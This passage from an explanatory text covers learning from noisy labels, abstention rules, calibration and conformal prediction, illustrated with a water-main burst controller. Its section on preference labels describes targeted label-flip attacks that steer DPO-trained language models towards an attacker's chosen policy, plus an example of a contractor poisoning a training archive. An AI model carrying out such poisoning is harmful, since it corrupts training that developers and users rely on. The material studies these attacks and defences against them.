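The noise does narrow the gaps between them. Suppose one rule is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and another in 10 per cent. With perfect reports, their disagreement rates are 8 percentage points apart. If 20 per cent of reports are wrong, the rates are 21.2 and 26 per cent, and the gap is 4.8 points. If 40 per cent are wrong, it is only 1.6 points. Chance variation in a measured rate shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of reports needed to see the gap grows as

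1 / (1 − 2η)²

Learning a rule takes about 2.8 times as many reports when 20 per cent of them are wrong as when all are correct, 25 times as many when 40 per cent are wrong, and 100 times as many when 45 per cent are wrong. A rule that takes one year to learn from perfect reports would take 25 years at a 40 per cent error rate.

The rate at which reports miss bursts often differs from the rate at which they give false alarms. An appendix to *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020) extends Laird's proof to two unequal rates, provided that both stay below the same known bound. Engineers can estimate the bound from data, as Diochnos shows for the equal-rate case. In that case, a perfect rule disagrees with the reports at a rate of η, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules is a fair estimate of η. But this works only if one of the candidates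 is perfect. No rule is perfect for a controller that measures only pressure, because an open hydrant and a burst can cause the same pressure drop.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take too long. Diochnos gives the example of rules that require several conditions to hold together, such as "gauges 3, 7 and 12 are all low". Minimising disagreements is computationally hard even for rules this simple.

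### When the errors can be concentrated

Kearns and Li studied a much harsher kind of noise. Chance still decides which records an adversary may corrupt, but he can replace the whole record, inventing the case as well as the label. They proved that no algorithm can then guarantee an error below ε if the share of corrupted records is

ε / (1 + ε)

or more. For a target error of 5 per cent, the limit is just under 4.8 per cent, whereas random flips are tolerable at any rate below 50 per cent.

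A hypothetical example shows why this limit exists. Suppose the archive holds 10,000 honest records, and 500 of them are pressure drops on frosty nights, all caused by bursts. A dishonest contractor adds another 500 records, about 4.8 per cent of the new total, all of them invented pressure drops on frosty nights without a burst. The archive now contains 500 frosty drops with a burst and 500 without. It would look the same if frosty drops were never caused by bursts and the contractor had invented 500 that were. As with the two contaminated bell curves in the previous section, no one can tell from the archive, however large it is, which explanation is true, and a controller that guesses wrong will err in 5 per cent of real cases.

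If the contractor could change only the labels of randomly chosen records, he would get about 4.8 per cent of the frosty drops, the same share as of any other kind, and more than 95 per cent of the frosty labels would stay correct. The amount of corruption is the same in both cases, but in the first he can concentrate it where there is little uncorrupted data to outweigh it.

Massart noise lies between random label flips and Kearns and Li's malicious noise. The chance of a flip may vary from case to case, and an adversary may choose how, but that chance never exceeds a known limit η below one half. So for any kind of case, most labels are correct in the long run. Diochnos shows that when an adversary can change only labels, and only on randomly selected examples, learning needs no more data than under random flips at the maximum rate.

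That result assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect. Without one, Massart noise can change how the rules rank. Suppose rule A is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, and operators always report those cases correctly. Rule B is wrong in 6 per cent, and operators report those cases wrongly 40 per cent of the time. A disagrees with the reports 4 percentage points more often than a perfect rule would, and B only 6 × (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 1.2 points more often, so B looks better than A although it is wrong more often. Massart noise also makes computation harder. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos gave the first fast algorithm for linear rules under Massart noise in 2019, but it guarantees only a disagreement rate close to the limit η, even if the flip rate is far lower in most cases.

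### Correcting for unequal error rates

When engineers know how often reports are wrong in each direction, they can correct for the errors during training. A system learns by reducing a loss, a penalty that depends on its decision and on what really happened. In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues showed how to replace that loss with one whose average over the noisy reports equals the original loss computed from the true outcomes.

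Let a be the share of real bursts that the reports miss, and b the share of harmless drops that they record as bursts. L(burst) and L(none) are the true losses of some decision. The corrected losses C(burst) and C(none), which depend on what the report says, have to satisfy two equations:

(1 − a) × C(burst) + a × C(none) = L(burst)

b × C(burst) + (1 − b) × C(none) = L(none)

The first covers cases with a real burst, which the reports record correctly with probability 1 − a. The second covers harmless drops. Solving them gives

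C(burst) = [(1 − b) × L(burst) − a × L(none)] / (1 − a − b)

C(none) = [(1 − a) × L(none) − b × L(burst)] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the reports miss 30 per cent of bursts and wrongly record a burst for 10 per cent of harmless drops. The controller closes the main, and the true loss is 0 if there was a burst and 1 if there was not. The corrected loss is −0.5 when the report says "burst" and about 1.17 when it says "no burst". The average corrected loss matches the true loss in both cases: over many real bursts it is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.17 = 0, and over many harmless drops it is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 1.17 = 1.

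The denominator, 1 − a − b, is the operators' true-positive rate minus their false-positive rate. This is the Youden index J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. An operator who is always right has a J of 1, and one whose reports are unrelated to the truth has a J of 0. An operator who always writes "no burst" can be highly accurate, like the controller that never closes, but his J is 0, so the formula divides by zero and his reports are useless for training.

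A low J makes the corrected losses erratic. Subtracting one from the other gives

C(burst) − C(none) = [L(burst) − L(none)] / J

so each report moves the total by 1/J times as much as it would without the correction. The variance this adds grows as 1/J², and so does the number of reports needed to average it out. When the two error rates are equal, J is 1 − 2η, and this is the same factor that Angluin and Laird found.

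Rare events put more strain on the method. On the earlier figures, the controller should act when the chance of a burst exceeds about 1 per cent. But operators who invent bursts in 10 per cent of harmless drops will report them 10 per cent of the time for a kind of drop that never comes from a burst. A controller that takes the reports at face value will close the main every time. To correct for this, it has to convert the share q of reports that say "burst" into a true probability:

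p = (q − b) / J

A true chance of 1 per cent corresponds to a q of about 10.6 per cent, so the controller must distinguish 10.6 from 10.0. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the controller needs about 10,000 reports on similar drops. The engineers also need to know b very precisely. If they believe it is 9 per cent when it is really 10, the formula gives harmless drops a 1.6 per cent chance of being bursts, and the controller again closes the main for all of them.

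### Estimating error rates without the truth

The obvious way to measure an operator's error rate is to compare his reports with the truth, but often nobody has dug up the pipe. Dawid and Skene published a way round this in 1979, for cases in which several people have judged the same thing. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. The method works in rounds:

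1. Take the majority opinion on each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each person's error rates by comparing their answers with the guess.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible truth, giving more weight to people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

It may seem odd that this can work, since the truth never enters the calculation. The information comes from how often people agree. Suppose three operators make errors independently, and each is equally likely to err on bursts and on harmless drops. The first two agree on 74 per cent of cases, the first and third on 58 per cent, and the second and third on 56 per cent. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For two independent operators with error rates e₁ and e₂, this number equals (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Therefore

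(1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

and the first operator is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic gives 20 per cent for the second and 40 per cent for the third.

Error rates also determine how much each opinion should count. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, an independent source with error rate e should be weighted by its log-odds of being right, ln[(1 − e)/e]. An operator who is wrong 10 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20. One who is wrong 40 per cent of the time gets 0.41, and five such operators together get 2.03. If the more accurate operator says "burst" and the other five say "no burst", the probability of a burst is about 54 per cent, although a majority vote would choose "no burst" by five to one. If a sixth operator with a 40 per cent error rate also said "no burst", that answer would become the more likely one.

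All of this requires errors to be independent. Suppose two operators copy the controller's conclusion from the screen without inspecting anything, while a third goes out and looks. The two copyists always agree, so their score with each other is 1, and each has the same score with the third operator. The formula then gives (1 − 2e)² = 1 for each copyist, which means an estimated error rate of zero. The method would therefore trust the copyists completely and train the controller on its own conclusions.

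### Keeping track of who said what

Engineers can't estimate a source's error rate unless they know which reports came from it. The provenance records that Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2017 for tracing bad data would also identify each report's source. Suppose one good operator and five weak ones, with the same error rates as before, file equal numbers of reports on different cases. If the utility discards their names, the pooled reports are wrong 35 per cent of the time and have a J of 0.3. The value of a report grows roughly as J², so six pooled reports, one from each operator, are worth 6 × 0.09 = 0.54 of a perfect report. With names attached, they are worth 0.64 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.84, about 56 per cent more.

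Snorkel, which Ratner and colleagues released in 2017, collects labels from many imperfect sources and estimates each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree, much as Dawid and Skene did. It then weights the labels by these estimates and trains a model on the result. *Machine Unlearning*, by Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), reduces the computation needed to remove bad records after training. The method divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. If a utility keeps each depot's reports in one part, it can remove a dishonest depot's reports by retraining only the model for that part.

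Datasets often lack the records these tools need. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 per cent of them, even though a licence is much easier to record than who supplied each label.

### Tests on preference labels

Much of the recent testing of noise correction comes from language model training. A person, or sometimes another AI model, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the language model to make the marked answer more likely relative to the other. If the label is flipped, meaning the worse answer is marked, DPO makes that answer more likely relative to the better one.

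In 2024 Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan adapted the 2013 correction to this setting. Their method, rDPO, needs an assumed flip rate ε, the same for every pair, and uses the loss

[(1 − ε) × loss of the pair as recorded − ε × loss of the pair reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the earlier formula with a and b both equal to ε.

The correction can work well when labels are flipped at random. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) randomly flipped 30 per cent of 160,000 human preference labels. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the resulting model's choices among 100 candidate answers departed from those of a model trained on the original labels. The divergence was 0.041 for plain DPO and 0.010 for rDPO, which was given the true flip rate.

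The benefit was much smaller in a test on a full language model. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia to avoid harmful answers, with 0 to 30 per cent of labels flipped at random. At 30 per cent, one automatic safety judge rated 69 per cent of answers unsafe after plain DPO, 66 per cent after rDPO and 22 per cent after the paper's own method. That method does not need a flip rate. It partly reverses labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned so far, and limits the influence of the pairs with the highest losses. But most of its advantage was present with no labels flipped, when the figures were 57 per cent for plain DPO, 58 for rDPO and 13 for the new method. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the new method trains better in general than that it handles flips better.

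People are unlikely to make mistakes at the same rate on every pair, and may make more when the answers are long, for example. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip probability vary from pair to pair. They estimate it with a small logistic model that uses features such as the answers' lengths, and alternate between training this model and training the language model. The method ignores a label if its estimated flip probability is one half, and can learn the opposite of the label if the probability is higher.

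They tested this by flipping up to 40 per cent of labels, using their own logistic model to choose the pairs. With 40 per cent flipped in the UltraFeedback dataset, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with plain DPO picked the better answer in 52 per cent of clean test pairs, hardly better than guessing. It scored 48 per cent with rDPO and 71 per cent with the new method. On the larger models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the new method scored between 78 and 79 per cent at the same flip rate, and every other method scored below 67 per cent.

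These flips broke Massart's condition. Xu and colleagues flipped every pair whose computed flip probability was at least 0.8 and left the rest alone, so for some kinds of pair all the labels were wrong. The method still worked because such pairs were recognisable. It also helped that logistic models were used both to make the flips and to estimate them, although the researchers made the task harder by giving their estimator only the length features. The gain was smaller when another AI model judged the written answers. With 40 per cent of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, the small model's answers beat those of its starting version 70 per cent of the time with the new method and 64 per cent with plain DPO.

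An adversary can choose the flips that do the most harm. Yang and colleagues tested two such attacks, each with the same 30 per cent budget as their random flips. One flips the pairs with the largest potential effect on training. The other flips pairs that together push the model towards a policy the attacker has chosen. The table gives the deviation from training on clean labels, so lower is better.

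| Method | No flips | Random flips | Most influential pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Worst-case (Wasserstein) | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Under the targeted attack, rDPO did almost four times as badly as no correction, even with the right flip rate. If 30 per cent of labels are flipped at random, in any group of similar pairs 70 per cent push the model the right way and 30 per cent push it the wrong way. The net push is 0.4 of what it should be, and rDPO divides by 0.4 to restore it. But if an attacker has flipped most of a group, the net push is in the wrong direction, and dividing by 0.4 makes it 2.5 times as large.

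Trimming, one of Yang and colleagues' own methods, removes the pairs whose labels would have the most influence if flipped. It works very well when the attacker flips exactly those labels. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, so trimming caught only 42 per cent of them and discarded many good labels.

The last row is a distributionally robust method, like those in the previous section. Its result hardly changes from column to column. Its deviation is about ten times that of rDPO under random flips and about a tenth of rDPO's under targeted ones. It also departs from clean training when no labels are flipped, which noise correction does not. The experiment used a simple model on top of fixed text features, and 30 per cent is a deliberately severe test, so these gaps may differ in size in full language models.

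### When the data cannot reveal the noise

Suppose operators report a burst in 28 per cent of drops of a certain kind. The reports may be perfect, in which case 28 per cent are bursts. But 40 per cent could be bursts, if operators miss 30 per cent of them and never report bursts that didn't happen. Or 30 per cent could be bursts, if operators miss 30 per cent of them and falsely report bursts in 10 per cent of the other drops. All three explanations give 28 per cent. More reports would make that figure more precise, but the utility still couldn't tell which explanation was right.

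Extra assumptions or sources can settle the matter. If engineers know of a kind of drop that never comes from a burst, the share of "burst" reports on it is the false-positive rate. The agreement calculation above needs at least three independent operators, because two provide only one agreement rate for estimating two unknown error rates. Even with three, the agreement rates would be the same if every operator were wrong as often as he now seems to be right, so engineers also have to assume that most operators do better than chance.

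Flip rates that vary from case to case are harder to estimate, because a sufficiently flexible noise model can attribute any pattern in the labels to error. If people keep marking the longer answer as better, they may prefer long answers, or they may be tired and favour whatever looks thorough, and the labels are the same either way. A correction that treats a real preference as noise will remove it, just as filtering can remove genuine records of frosty nights.

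Xu and colleagues prove that their method finds the right flip model under certain conditions. These include that the features vary enough for their effects to be separable, and that the preference model is already accurate, which is what training is supposed to achieve. In practice, they begin with a warm-up phase, in which the partly trained language model is used to train the flip model before the two start to alternate. In one configuration, on a second dataset with 20 per cent flips, leaving out the warm-up cut test accuracy from 98.6 to 85 per cent.

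A utility can also send an inspector to check a random sample of its reports. This estimates the operators' error rates without assuming that their errors are independent or knowing why they make them. But the false-positive rate in the earlier example had to be right to within about 0.6 percentage points. After 1,000 inspections of harmless drops, an estimate of 10 per cent has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and reducing that to 0.3 takes 10,000 inspections. Estimating how many bursts the operators miss takes even more. If only 10 cases in 10,000 are bursts, a random sample has to include about 100,000 cases to find 100 of them.

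## Declining to decide when confidence is low

Most of the effort in a random check of 100,000 reports goes to cases that nobody doubted. If the controller could flag the cases it was likely to get wrong, people could concentrate on those. Suppose it misjudges 670 of 10,000 pressure drops, and 400 of these mistakes are among 1,000 drops that it flags as doubtful. If an operator judges those 1,000 instead and gets them all right, the number of mistakes falls to 270 without any change to the model.

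The argument for abstention is that a system does not have to be right in every case if it can identify the cases where it may be wrong. A worst-case method can make a controller more cautious in every decision, whereas abstention changes only the doubtful ones.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow, who published its best-known form in 1970. It compares the expected cost of each decision with the cost of abstaining. Suppose that wrongly closing the main costs 1, wrongly leaving it open costs 20, and asking an operator costs 0.5. If the probability of a burst is p, the expected costs are:

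- 1 − p for closing the main
- 20p for leaving it open
- 0.5 for asking

Leaving the main open has a lower expected loss than asking when 20p is less than 0.5, so when p is below 2.5 per cent. Closing it has a lower expected loss than asking when 1 − p is less than 0.5, so when p is above 50 per cent. Between these two values, the controller should ask. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from open to closed when p reached 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, where either choice has an expected loss of about 0.95. Asking is therefore worthwhile for some values of p as long as the loss from asking is less than about 0.95.

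In Chow's own version, every mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs c, so a system answers only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule in which c can differ from case to case. For a water main, the cost of asking can depend on whether the main has burst, because the street floods while the operator is thinking. If the delay adds 3.5 to the cost when there is a burst, asking costs 0.5 + 3.5p, where p is the probability of a burst, and is the best choice only when p is between about 3 and 11 per cent. The costs of mistakes vary too, and if the main feeds a hospital and wrongly closing it also costs 20, a controller with the original asking cost of 0.5 should close it only if the probability of a burst is above 97.5 per cent.

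The controller doesn't always need a precise probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on. With the original costs, it closes the main whether the chance of a burst is 80 or 95 per cent.

### Calibration

At 3:10 a.m., the controller estimated an 80 per cent chance of a burst. Under Chow's rule, it should close the main, with an expected loss of 0.2. But if bursts occur in only 30 per cent of the cases where it estimates 80 per cent, the expected loss from closing is 0.7, and the controller should have asked a person to decide.

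A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the drops to which a calibrated controller gives an 80 per cent chance of a burst, about 80 per cent are bursts. A calibrated controller may still be unable to tell bursts from harmless drops. If 30 per cent of all drops are bursts, a controller that gives every drop a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but by Chow's rule it would send every case to an operator. A controller that gives every burst 60 per cent and every harmless drop 55 per cent separates the two perfectly, but it is badly calibrated and would close the main every time. Engineers can repair this second controller by translating its figures into observed frequencies, but that would not help the first, because its figures contain no information about individual drops.

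*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) gives two extreme examples of the difference between calibration and accuracy. A model that states 0 per cent confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if they are all correct.

Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration in a subgroup. Say the controller gives each of 1,000 drops a 2 per cent chance of being a burst, and 20 of them are bursts, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 11 of the 100 drops on frosty nights are bursts, the true chance on those nights is 11 per cent. Leaving the main open then costs 2.2 on average, more than four times the cost of asking.

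According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. An alternative is to set two cut-offs on the system's raw scores, choosing the pair with the lowest total cost. This avoids interpreting the scores as probabilities, but the cut-offs may still be wrong when conditions change, for example if they were chosen using data from mild winters and then applied in a hard frost.

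### How many cases to decide

A system that declines more cases usually makes fewer mistakes on the rest, but each further reduction requires declining more cases than the last. In the opening example, the 1,000 most doubtful drops contained 400 mistakes. Suppose the next 2,000 contain 200, and the remaining 7,000 contain 70.

| Drops passed on | Share decided | Mistakes remaining | Error rate on decided drops |
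|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 670 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 270 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 70% | 70 | 1.0% |

Selective prediction is the practice of declining to decide cases when confidence is low. The operators prevent 40 mistakes per 100 declined cases in the first batch, but only 10 per 100 in the next. Researchers compare systems by their error rates when each decides the same share of cases, because otherwise a system can look accurate simply by declining almost everything.

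Chow also found that, under his rule, the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies the result to quantum measurement, shows how. The calculation works because the rule declines a case as soon as its chance of error exceeds the permitted limit. If lowering the limit from 1 per cent to just below it causes 7,000 more drops to be declined, each has about a 1 per cent chance of error, so deciding them all should produce about 70 mistakes. Engineers can work this out without digging up any pipes, but only if the controller's probabilities are right.

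### Conformal prediction

In the late 1990s, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing conformal prediction, which gives a guarantee even when a system's probabilities are poor. Suppose the utility accepts a 10 per cent error rate and has 99 past pressure drops that crews have investigated and that were not used in training.

1. For each of the 99 drops, the engineers calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the controller gave to the true answer. If it said "80 per cent burst", the score is 0.2 if there was a burst and 0.8 if there was not.
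2. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 90 per cent of 99 + 1 is 90. Say this score is 0.85.
3. For a new drop, the controller calculates the score that each answer would have if it were true. It keeps every answer with a score of 0.85 or less, which here means a probability of at least 15 per cent.
4. If one answer is left, the controller acts on it. If both are left, or neither, it asks an operator.

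The controller closes the main when the probability of a burst is 95 per cent, because "burst" is then the only answer not ruled out. At 80 per cent, "no burst" is also still possible, so the controller leaves the decision to a person.

The guarantee holds because, if the new drop comes from the same process as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being in the first 90, in which case the controller keeps the true answer. This is true however bad the model is, though with a bad model the controller will usually decline to decide more often.

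The 90 per cent is an average over cases and over possible sets of 99 calibration drops. The long-run rate for any one set varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The success rate when the controller acts can be much lower. Suppose it keeps both answers for 800 of 1,000 drops, and so doesn't act on them, and keeps a single answer for the other 200, which is wrong for 100 of them. It has then kept the true answer in 90 per cent of cases, but was wrong in half of the cases where it acted.

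Averages are especially misleading when the dangerous cases are rare. If only 10 in 10,000 decisions involve a burst, the controller could rule out a burst every time and still meet the guarantee. The utility can use 99 real bursts to set a separate cut-off, so that the controller keeps "burst" as a possible answer for at least 90 per cent of bursts on average. As with the random inspections, finding that many bursts takes about 100,000 cases. An error limit of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 bursts, because with fewer the method has to keep every answer.

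Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new case no longer comes from the same process as the calibration cases. In the eastern district, for example, pumps shut down at night, and the controller gives the routine drops there a high probability of being bursts. The true answer, "no burst", therefore often scores above 0.85, and the controller rules it out. More calibration cases from the west do not help, just as more training data from there does not.

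### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Stoica and colleagues proposed detecting inputs unlike the training data and abstaining on all of them. A common detection method estimates how probable each input is and flags the improbable ones, but it can miss faults. In the earlier example of 400 independent gauges, an ordinary night lies about 20 units from the centre of the data. If a fault replaces every reading with its long-run average, the record lies exactly at the centre, where the probability density is highest. The detector would then rate the faulty record as more normal than any real night. An engineer could also flag records too close to the centre, but would have to think of this fault first.

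No detector can recognise every kind of unfamiliar input, because a usable one has to accept most familiar inputs. If conditions change so that the only inputs that occur are ones the detector accepts, but in new proportions or with new meanings, it never raises an alarm. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that no method is guaranteed to do better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that detection cannot be learned in several general settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and found conditions under which it can.

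A detector that measures only pressure cannot distinguish a drop to 2.0 bar in the eastern district from the same drop in the west. If the engineers also record the district, a one-line rule can flag every eastern case. The proofs do not rule out detectors designed for particular changes, but the designers have to know which changes to look for.

### Passing cases on and gathering more information

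A doubtful case can also go to another model. Stoica and colleagues suggested chaining models that decline to decide when unsure, to save computing power and make predictions more accurate. Suppose a small model uses 1 unit of computing per case, decides 90 per cent of cases and gets 1 per cent of those wrong. It passes the rest to a large model, which uses 20 units per case and gets 5 per cent of these harder cases wrong. This chain, or cascade, uses 3 units per case on average, compared with 20 for the large model alone, and gets 1.4 per cent of all cases wrong. Even with a perfect large model, 0.9 per cent would be wrong, because the small model doesn't pass on the cases it gets wrong with confidence.

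For a model at the start of a chain, declining questions it would get wrong matters more than broad knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested models on 6,000 factual questions and told them to answer only if confident. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to only 26 per cent of the rest. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like this may suit systems that send difficult queries to outside tools.

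Taking another measurement can cost less than asking an operator. Suppose the controller puts the chance of a burst at 20 per cent and can read a flow meter that is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a burst. A positive reading raises the chance to 83 per cent, so the controller closes the main. A negative reading lowers it to 1.3 per cent, so the controller leaves the main open. On average, wrong closures then cost 0.04 and missed bursts cost 0.2, for a total of 0.24. Asking an operator costs 0.5, so reading the meter is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.26, provided that the meter's errors are independent of the gauge's.

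*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) compared three policies in a simulation of 50 animals looking for food among 20 stationary predators. The animals identified food from labels that were sometimes wrong. One group acted on whichever answer seemed likelier, another abstained unless they were at least 65 per cent confident, and the third took a closer look when unsure. With up to 10 per cent of labels wrong, all three groups survived for about 700 of the 750 time steps. With half the labels wrong, the first group survived for only about 200 steps, and the group that took a closer look survived longest.

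Looking again caused more of the abstaining animals to starve as the noise increased. Abstaining gave little protection when predators were especially likely to look like food. At the highest noise level in that version, the abstaining animals did about as badly as the ones that never abstained. The simulation made a second look more accurate than the first, and an abstaining animal moved in a random direction, which is not a safe default. For the valve controller, a second reading helps only if it is better than the first or has different errors.

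### Why language models guess

Language models can say "I don't know", but they often instead give a confident false answer, known as a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the way developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that maximises its score never abstains. Of ten influential tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

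They also argue that the first stage of training produces errors even if the training text is perfectly accurate. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already linked such errors to facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. "Calibrated" in the title describes how often the model produces different texts, not any confidence it states. A finished system can still avoid these errors by abstaining, and one that always said "I don't know" would make none.

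Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right should answer when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. This is Chow's rule written as an exam instruction. At a threshold of 75 per cent a mistake costs 3 points, and at 90 per cent it costs 9.

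The later paper on accuracy and hallucinations tested how grading affects the choice between systems. The researchers asked four models 4,326 factual questions and tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives average scores for prompts that stated no grading rule.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with 1-point penalty | Same, with safeguard |
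|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who judged the four models on accuracy alone would reject the safeguard for all of them, but would adopt it for all of them if each mistake lost a point. The two scoring methods can differ more when comparing one model with another. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent of the questions right and 76.8 per cent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini was less accurate but made about a quarter as many mistakes. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so it had been declining some questions that it could answer.

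These experiments show that the choice of score can favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing by existing models comes from past grading. A single penalty also treats all mistakes as equally serious, a simplification that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The valve controller, for example, needs only 50 per cent confidence to close the main but 97.5 per cent to leave it open. An exam with these thresholds should deduct 1 point for a wrong "burst" and 39 for a wrong "no burst".

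### How well language models abstain

In 2025, Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models and scored each by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of correct ones. A system that always abstains would score 0, which is better than all but three of the models. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 on its high setting answered slightly more questions correctly (39 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Opus), but it gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the rest.

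Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because the question set has changed. But the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the improvement.

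The ranking still depends on the penalty for a mistake. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68 per cent of questions correctly, so its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22 per cent wrong. If the penalty were 9 points per mistake instead of 1, the same answers would score about −130. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59 per cent correct and fewer than 5 per cent wrong, so its answers would score about 17 under the higher penalty. Either model might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty.

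A model with a good overall score may still abstain in the wrong cases. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct answer among the options and then with a wrong option in its place. With the correct answer present, abstention rates ranged from 0 to 63 per cent. Replacing it raised the rates by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models. Abstention rates therefore depended much more on the model than on whether the question had a correct option.

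AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of 20 datasets, measures this more directly. According to *TIAR* (2026), it reports the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines and the share of its abstentions that are justified. The AI model that grades the answers matched human judgements only 82.3 per cent of the time, so small differences between systems' scores mean little.

Robots have to decline impossible or unclear instructions as well as difficult questions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading vision-language models, which work from images as well as text, on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. The models abstained in 41.3 per cent of cases where the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but in only 2.6 per cent of cases where the instruction could refer to more than one object. In the GPT 5.4 family, larger models were hardly better, and models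 abstained less often when set to reason more. The paper suggests that further reasoning may lead a model to construct a plausible plan when it should decline.

Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt may not help either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75 per cent, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the rate by less than 1 percentage point, when it should have raised it. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, they hardly took the threshold into account. The four larger models in the grading experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard all four still scored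 below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

Engineers can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability, and accepted the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. A stricter threshold therefore never lets more answers through. When Moon fitted the conversion on the test questions themselves, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50 per cent, but its advantage at 75 per cent was uncertain. When Moon fitted the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, the method did worse than the "I abstain" line at 75 per cent.

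## Designing systems to contain component errors

Moon put the confidence threshold in ordinary software outside the model, so the model could not bypass it. Safety engineers apply the same idea to whole systems. They assume that every component will sometimes be wrong, including the gauge, the model, the operator and any device that monitors them, so they arrange the components to make the system robust.

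The best argument for designing systems to contain errors is that no single part has to be perfect. An airliner can land after an engine stops because it has another engine. The system's design is also easier to inspect than a model. Nobody can list all the inputs on which a neural network goes wrong, but an engineer can check from a drawing whether one wrong answer is enough to cut off service to a hospital. And if the utility replaces the model, the barriers around it stay in place.

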